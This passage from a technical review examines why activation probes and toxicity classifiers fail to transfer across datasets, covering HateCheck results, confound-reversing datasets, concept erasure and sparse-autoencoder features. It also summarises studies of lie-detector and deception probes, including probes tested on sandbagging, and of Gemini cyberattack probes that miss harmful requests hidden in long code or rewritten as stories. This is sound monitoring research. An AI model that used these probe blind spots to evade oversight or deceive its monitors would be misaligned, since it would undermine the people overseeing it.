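| Denials, such as saying no member of a group deserves to die | Not hateful | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
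| Objections that quote hateful remarks | Not hateful | 173 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Abuse of an individual | Not hateful | 65 | 27.7% | 55.4% | 84.6% |

A classifier that labeled every text "hateful" would be right on 68.8% of the suite. Both BERT classifiers scored lower overall, at 63.2% and 60.2%, while Perspective API scored 76.6%. Perspective API was better than either BERT classifier at recognizing hate, but worse at recognizing denials of hate.

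The two BERT classifiers share an architecture, so the differences between them come mainly from their training data. The one trained on offensive-language tweets wrongly flagged 79% of the neutral statements that name a group, while the one trained on Founta flagged 41%. But the classifier trained on offensive-language tweets was more accurate on sentences about disabled people, at 71.0% compared with 37.1%.

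The fourth system, SiftNinja, shows why a single row can mislead. It got every neutral statement right only because it called almost nothing hateful, and it caught 9% of the hateful sentences. A probe with a badly placed threshold would produce similar results. HateCheck sentences average about nine words, so averaging the activations could easily shift the scores of a probe trained on longer comments. A better measure is the AUROC between two contrasting tests, such as open dislike of a group and praise of the same group. An AUROC near 0.5 there would mean that the probe detects mentions of the group and little else.

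Some labels also need changing for a toxicity probe. HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as not hateful because it doesn't attack anyone's group identity, but Jigsaw's raters would probably call it toxic. The same goes for abuse of groups such as artists or capitalists. The two tests that cover these kinds of abuse have 127 sentences. Under the original labels, a probe trained on Jigsaw would lose points for detecting toxicity as Jigsaw defines it.

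Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that one weakness is absent. They left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and the test sentences are too short and plain to resemble most real comments. Results in English may not hold in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

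### Datasets that reverse a confound

HateCheck tests for many weaknesses at once, while a confound dataset tests for one by reversing the relation between the label and the suspected confound. If a probe's scores track the confound, its AUROC drops below 0.5 on this dataset.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for probes that detect whether a language model's answer is true or false. Models normally give true answers, follow instructions and say what they find likely, so a probe trained on truth may have learned any of these. The researchers built three datasets to separate them:

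- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains worked examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and breaks the instruction, while a wrong one follows it.

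The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes. The first column is for answers the model itself gave, either as an ordinary assistant or while playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist.

| What the probe was trained on | Model's own answers | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
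| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Four of these five scored well on the model's own answers but fell well below chance on compliance. The last one scored 0.96 on compliance, but that is hardly a success because it ranked the other answers mostly backwards.

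Even the scores in the first column are inflated, because false answers always followed a prompt that assigned a character and true answers never did. When von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the score of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

A probe can use the concept and still have an AUROC of 0.5 or lower. In the two-feature model, one such probe gives the confound half as much weight as toxicity. If every toxic text lacks the confound and every harmless text has it, the two effects cancel and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. On texts where the confound is unrelated to the label, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.82. A reversed dataset is good for detecting a confound, but a balanced one is better for estimating how much harm the confound does in practice.

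A probe can also pass these tests and still fail on other texts. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound datasets, but its AUROC was 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The researchers take this to mean that there are other confounds they haven't found.

### Setting toxicity against swearing and group names

The same design would work for toxicity. It needs toxic and harmless texts for every combination of swearing and group names, as in these invented examples:

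| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No swearing, no group | You're too dim to have an opinion. | The bus is late again. |
| Swearing, no group | Shut up, you damn fool. | That was a damn good concert. |
| No swearing, group | Immigrants never give anything back. | Two immigrants run the bakery. |
| Swearing and group | Damn immigrants ruin every street. | Those immigrants bake damn good bread. |

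One test compares toxic texts without swearing to harmless texts with it, keeping group mentions the same in both sets. A probe that detects swearing would score below 0.5 on this test. A second test compares toxic texts that name no group to harmless texts that do, and a probe that detects group names would score below 0.5 there. The balanced version uses equal numbers of texts from all eight combinations of toxicity, swearing and group mention.

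HateCheck contains enough sentences for a rough test. Its 65 sentences abusing individuals would first need to be relabelled as toxic and checked for stray swear words. They could then be compared with 100 harmless sentences that contain swearing, and separately with 315 neutral or positive statements that name a group. By Hai and Li's formula, the first comparison could reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.62 or more. The second is less precise than its size suggests. If each template appears once for each of the seven groups, the 315 statements amount to only 45 different sentences, and the lowest AUROC the comparison could reliably detect is about 0.64.

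### A protocol for a Jigsaw probe that fails on ToxiGen

Suppose that a linear probe trained on Jigsaw comments has an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out comments and 0.71 on ToxiGen. These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented. The following steps start with the cheapest:

1. **Reset the threshold.** At its old threshold the probe is 58% accurate on equal numbers of toxic and benign statements. The best threshold, chosen on a small labelled sample, gives 66%.
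2. **Train a new probe on ToxiGen,** with the same layer and pooling. It has an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82% on held-out statements. The activations therefore contain information that the Jigsaw probe misses, and the threshold accounts for only 8 of the 24 points between 58% and 82%.
3. **Relabel a sample under one definition.** Raters judge 400 ToxiGen statements by Jigsaw's instructions. The same raters also apply ToxiGen's rule, because otherwise a change could come from the people instead of the definition. The two rules give different labels for 40 statements, and the Jigsaw probe's AUROC against the Jigsaw-style labels is 0.73, barely higher than before.
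4. **Run text baselines.** A word-count classifier trained on the same Jigsaw comments has an AUROC of 0.91 on Jigsaw and 0.60 on ToxiGen. The probe does better than word counts on ToxiGen, but not by much.
5. **Score each combination of swearing and group names separately,** on the held-out Jigsaw comments.
6. **Test matched pairs.** On ParaDetox, the probe scores the toxic version higher in 97% of pairs. The researchers then edit a few words of some ToxiGen statements so that they no longer demean anyone. On these pairs the figure is 62%, compared with 88% for the probe trained on ToxiGen.

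The fifth step gives these results for 10,000 comments:

| Jigsaw comments | Toxic | Harmless | AUROC within the group of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swearing, no group | 180 | 8,500 | 0.72 |
| Swearing, no group | 600 | 130 | 0.71 |
| No swearing, group | 70 | 350 | 0.70 |
| Swearing and group | 150 | 20 | 0.66 |

The overall AUROC of 0.93 is well above that of any row because in 74% of all toxic–harmless pairs, the toxic comment contains swearing and the harmless one doesn't. Nearly all ToxiGen statements belong in the third row, where the probe's AUROC on Jigsaw was 0.70, so the failure was predictable from Jigsaw alone. The last row has only 20 harmless comments, so its 0.66 is too uncertain to compare with the others.

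These results suggest that the probe learned to detect swearing more than toxicity. The model may also represent Jigsaw's insults and ToxiGen's stereotypes in unrelated ways. To check, one can train another probe on Jigsaw comments, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones in each row of the table. If that probe reaches 0.84 on ToxiGen, the model already had a usable direction, and the original training data kept the first probe from learning it. If it stays near 0.71 despite ranking comments well within every row, it becomes more likely that the model has no feature shared by the two kinds of text.

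Other results would lead to other explanations:

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The Jigsaw probe's AUROC on ToxiGen is close to the new probe's, and a new threshold restores the accuracy | Misplaced threshold |
| The AUROC is low with ToxiGen's labels but high once raters apply Jigsaw's definition | Different definitions of "toxic" |
| The new probe does well, relabelling changes little, and the Jigsaw probe ranks poorly within each combination of swearing and group names | The probe learned something other than toxicity |
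| The new probe does well and relabelling changes little, but the Jigsaw probe ranks well within each combination, and balancing its training data doesn't help | No shared toxicity feature at that layer |
| The new probe also does badly | None of the four yet: the cause may be noisy labels, too few texts, or information that a linear probe can't read |

The fourth row is the hardest to establish because an unmeasured confound would produce the same result. If the toxic Jigsaw comments were also angrier than the harmless ones in every row, the probe could rank them well by anger and still fail on ToxiGen's calm statements. Adding anger to the table as a third property would test for this, but it would double the number of cells and leave fewer comments in each.

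## Training choices that improve transfer

If a confound makes a probe fail on a new dataset, weakening the confound's link to the toxic label in the training data should improve transfer. In the two-feature model, the confound agrees with the label in 90% of source texts, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.65 on a target where the two are unrelated. Collecting more texts from the same source doesn't change that AUROC. Adding an equally large dataset in which the confound and the label are unrelated lowers the agreement to 70% and the confound's weight from 1.6 to 0.8, and raises the AUROC to 0.75.

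Researchers have tested most remedies on concepts other than toxicity, such as deception or requests for help with hacking. The main exception is sparse-autoencoder features, which they have tested on toxicity in several languages.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Some probes transfer well. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote all the training conversations, while the test texts came from six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, red-teaming prompts and records of software-tool use. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. Each test set was half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so, unlike in Fomin's collection,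 recognizing which dataset a text came from didn't help.

This was an easier transfer than one from Jigsaw to ToxiGen in at least two ways. GPT-4o labelled the training and test texts by the same procedure, so the definition of stakes didn't change. McKenzie and colleagues also dropped every text that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes or was unsure about, which removed the borderline cases.

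The researchers also took more care over the training texts than most creators of toxicity datasets. They had GPT-4o generate situations and then write queries for each one in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles, which makes register a poor predictor of the label. They then used a word-count classifier to find and remove texts whose label could be guessed from words like "minor" or "trivial".

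*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) partly tests these explanations. It reused four of the six test sets, with their GPT-4o labels, but had four other language models write the training conversations. Probes on Gemma-3-27B had a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 when trained on 590 conversations written from a prompt with only a definition and an example, and 0.93 to 0.95 when the prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Good transfer therefore doesn't require the same model to write the training texts and label the test texts. Filtering the generated texts by wording or form made no difference, so McKenzie and colleagues' word filter probably wasn't the main reason for their success either.

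Neither study kept its test sources completely unseen. Checkervarty used labelled texts from the test sources to decide when to stop training, and McKenzie and colleagues used texts from four of their six test sources to choose the type of probe.

The high-stakes probe still relied on certain words. It flagged a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%. A probe with an AUROC above 0.91 can therefore still rely on a confound and miss many cases.

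### How far one kind of text covers another

High-stakes conversations may simply have more in common with one another than different kinds of abuse do. Checkervarty measured this for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six test sets, each containing a different kind of conversation. For each test set, the study trained probes on conversations of the same kind, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without that kind. It then fitted a curve to the AUROC as the number of training conversations n increased:

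A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is its steepness. The probe has made half of its total gain when n = m. When the training conversations were of the same kind as the test set, m was only 7 to 17 for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how much the other kinds helped. The table gives medians for existing conversations rather than generated ones:

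| Concept | Mixed conversations needed to match one of the right kind | Share of the gain without the right kind | AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Following the instruction | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

High-stakes probes transferred well partly because training on almost any kind of high-stakes conversation prepared them for the other kinds. Probes for instruction-following needed training data that included every kind of instruction-following. Plain cosine similarity would not have predicted this difference, because the directions for different kinds were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts.

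Adding more training texts can make a probe worse if the texts are too narrow. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote conversations from the short definition of following instructions, the mean AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 conversations to 0.71 with 590. This would be expected if the probe was learning a misleading pattern more and more precisely. With the other three writers, the AUROC rose as conversations were added, but none got above 0.79.

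Three of the four test sets for the harmful-reply probes control for topic by pairing each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply. A probe that responds only to topic would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these sets. Probes trained on 590 conversations from the detailed prompt averaged 0.93 to 0.97, which topic can't explain. However, the harmless replies in one of the three sets are templated refusals, which a probe could easily recognize by their form.

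A rough rule from the study estimates how many times more data a mixture needs than a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The rule estimates how many times as many texts a mixture of kinds needs as a single kind. It uses K, the number of kinds, and T, the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. On existing conversations, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test sets. If toxic comments are divided into insults, threats, slurs and stereotypes, K is 4, and the mixture needs about 1.6 times as many texts when T is 0.9 and about 3.4 times as many when T is 0.6. Nobody has checked the rule on toxicity, but measuring T requires only a source dataset with labelled subtypes.

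Texts of nominally the same kind can still differ too much for a probe to transfer between them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect claims in a model's output that its sources don't support. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, these probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, a drop of 0.10 to 0.17, even though the training data included summaries. The choice of examples within a kind also matters. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that a few thousand well-chosen tweets helped their classifier more than the full set did.

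### Long texts and the shape of the probe

The way a probe combines tokens can cause the failure, so a different training set isn't always necessary. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on prompts with a short harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. Harmless long prompts built in a similar way averaged over 900,000 tokens.

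| How the probe combines tokens | Long texts in training | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, linear probe | No | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a learned weighting) | No | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention (a learned weighting) | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | No | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | No | 0.4% | 7.8% |

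Training on long texts and changing how the probes combined tokens worked almost equally well, but training on long texts took 22 times as much compute. Gemini's activations evidently contained the information the probes needed, and the first two probes diluted it.

Taking a maximum can also increase false positives. In the earlier example of one insult in fifty tokens, averaging over the whole text gave an AUROC of 0.70, while splitting the text into five windows of ten tokens and using the highest window average gives 0.76. But a harmless text now has five chances to score high, so at the old threshold of zero the probe flags 70% of harmless texts instead of 4%. Something similar may explain why a larger version of the probe in the table's last row missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

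Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their evidence for architecture is stronger, because their main comparison of training sets concerns long-context training, and a better architecture performed nearly as well. Neither approach solved the other distribution shifts. The window probe they selected for further work still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. For toxicity, the result mostly applies to detecting a single insult in a long post, and it doesn't address the difference between swearing and polite contempt.

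### Keeping only some directions

Another approach is to prevent the probe from using directions that are likely to carry confounds. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained on role-playing scenarios in which the model answers honestly or deceptively, and tested on other datasets, including one of reports about insider trading and one about sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly.

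They worked with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them:

1. Standardize the source activations and find their first 100 principal components.
2. For each component, collect the eight source texts with the highest values and the eight with the lowest.
3. Ask a language model to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how likely it is to hold in other settings.
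4. Keep the components that get the highest observed rating, which was 6, in two separate runs. There were 19.
5. Train a probe on the source labels using only those components, and test it on the targets.

For comparison, they also used target labels to pick a probe's components, adding one at a time as long as the AUROC on the target improved. The probe's weights still came from the source data.

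| Target | All directions | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On a third target, the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The 19 components with the largest variance did much worse than the chosen ones on the two harder targets, so using fewer dimensions can't explain the whole gain. This control is needed because reducing dimensions sometimes only makes up for a badly tuned probe. In *Grounding Probes*, reducing dimensions seemed to help a great deal, but once the researchers tuned the penalty on large weights, the full activations did about as well on the source data.

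Yoo and Skapars take the last column as evidence that a small transferable subspace exists. Their search could have found a fairly good probe even without one. If the source weights had no relation to the target, about half of the 100 components would still have a weight of the right sign by chance, and the search would tend to keep those. Their test on held-out target texts doesn't rule this out. The components the language model chose are better evidence, since it chose them without target data, but they recovered only a quarter of the possible gain on sandbagging. All these results come from one model and one source dataset.

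The same procedure could help a Jigsaw probe if different components represent swearing and contempt. If one component represents both, the language model has to keep or discard them together.

### Erasing a known confound

Someone who suspects a particular confound, such as swearing, can try to remove it from the activations with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) before training the probe. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for texts with and without the confound. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict the confound from the edited activations better than a constant guess.

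Toxic texts are more common among texts with the confound, so equalizing the two groups' averages also removes some of the toxicity signal. In the two-feature model with 90% agreement, x₁, which only toxicity affects, averages 0.8 for texts with the confound and −0.8 for texts without it, while x₂ averages 2 and −2. LEACE removes the difference along (0.8, 2), which leaves only the combination x₁ − 0.4x₂.

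| Probe | Source, 90% agreement | Target, 50% agreement | Target, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| After LEACE fitted on all source texts | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| After LEACE fitted on harmless source texts only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Erasing the confound with LEACE greatly improves AUROC on both targets, but the probe now gives the confound a negative weight. Someone who tested the probe only on held-out source texts would think erasure had ruined it. If the confound agreed with the label in every source text, LEACE would remove all linear information about the toxic label, leaving the probe nothing to learn.

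Fitting LEACE only on harmless texts avoids this in the model, because toxicity doesn't vary among them. For swearing, one would compare harmless comments with and without swear words. This requires enough harmless comments with swearing to estimate their average activations, and it assumes that swearing changes the activations the same way in harmless and hostile comments.

Results with related methods on real activations are discouraging. Kumar and colleagues found that repeatedly projecting out a probe's direction damaged features that the main task depended on, and Fomin found that removing the directions that identified datasets lowered average accuracy. For toxicity, it is also unclear what to erase, because removing everything that indicates swearing could make a probe better at detecting stereotypes but worse at detecting insults like "you damn fool".

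### Sparse-autoencoder features

Fomin looked for shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, swearing and contempt would be separate features even if their directions overlap in the original activation.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on a multilingual toxicity dataset. They used SAEs with up to 131,000 features on Gemma 2 models with 9 billion parameters. For each text, they summed each feature's activations over all tokens, set the feature to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained logistic regression on these binary values.

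Classifiers trained and tested on English had an F1 score above 0.99 at best. Those trained on English and tested on Spanish, Russian and German scored 15% to 20% lower than classifiers trained on the target language. Translating the texts into English first also gave lower scores than training on the target language, so unfamiliar vocabulary may not be the whole problem, although the translation itself can soften or distort abuse. F1 depends on the classification threshold, so choosing a new threshold might recover part of the loss.

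The classifiers trained on SAE features scored about 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the probes trained on ordinary activations. But the SAE classifiers used every token, while the ordinary probes used only the last one. Training an ordinary probe on activations averaged across all tokens would show how much the SAE itself contributed.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied another concept, whether a question is answerable. They looked for single sparse autoencoder features that detect this, selecting them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and testing them on other passages, yes-or-no questions, equations with missing variables, and questions about celebrities. On SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe about 90%. On the other datasets, neither method was consistently better, and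 both sometimes did badly.

Some features did work well on the datasets where the selected ones failed, but Heindrich and colleagues could not identify them from SQuAD. Combining several selected features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Cleaner features don't help if the source dataset still determines which ones the classifier uses. Fomin's experiments had the same problem, since many of the most heavily weighted SAE features depended on a single dataset.

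Answerability may also be several properties rather than one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 for ordinary probes transferred between two sets of unanswerable maths problems, in both directions and on all six models tested. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer had an AUROC of about 0.995 on their own dataset but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets. If insults and stereotypes are as loosely related as these kinds of unanswerable question, no choice of features will let a probe trained on one detect the other.

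### A few labelled target texts

The most direct remedy is to label some texts from the target dataset, but the number needed depends on what is wrong. If only the threshold is wrong, a few labels can be enough, because the threshold is a single number. In the two-feature model, suppose someone sets the threshold of a probe that uses only x₁ halfway between the average scores of 16 toxic and 16 harmless target texts. The probe's accuracy will typically be about 83.8%, compared with 84.1% for the best possible threshold.

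A new direction has as many numbers as the activation. If the noise is equal in all d coordinates, a difference-in-means probe trained on n texts, half of them toxic, has an AUROC of about

Φ(D² / √(2(D² + 4d/n)))

where D is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. With D = 2, a perfect direction has an AUROC of 0.92, and the formula gives:

| Coordinates | 32 texts | 256 texts |
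|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

A new probe with 1,024 coordinates, trained on 32 target texts, would rank texts less accurately than the confounded source probe, which has an AUROC of 0.65 without any target labels. Restricting the new probe to fewer directions helps, as long as they still contain the toxicity signal.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) shows that a new threshold can achieve little when a probe ranks inputs incorrectly. At their original thresholds, its safety probes for combined image and text inputs flagged up to 79.5% of harmless inputs in a new dataset. Resetting the thresholds using the scores of harmless examples from that dataset lowered this to about 5%, a guaranteed result because the same examples were used to set and test the thresholds. The probes still caught far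 fewer unsafe inputs than probes trained on the new dataset.

Adapting an existing probe to a new dataset may take fewer labels than training a new one. McKenzie and colleagues first trained their high-stakes probe on synthetic data. Training it further on just 32 texts from a target dataset clearly improved it. Even with 256 target texts, this approach worked better than training on the target texts alone.

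Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from few positive examples. With 1 to 10 positives, adding many negatives raised the average AUROC of their five best types of probe by about 0.05 compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared. Adding one or two positives written by a language model for each real one also helped, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated texts.

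The extra negatives did little for transfer. When the researchers tested the email-spam probes on text messages, the gain with 1 to 10 positives was 0.012, and the probes caught slightly less spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For toxicity, the kind of negatives probably matters more than the number. Thousands of random harmless comments are easy to collect, but very few will contain friendly swearing. Someone who wants a probe to classify friendly swearing as harmless would have to search for examples and label them.
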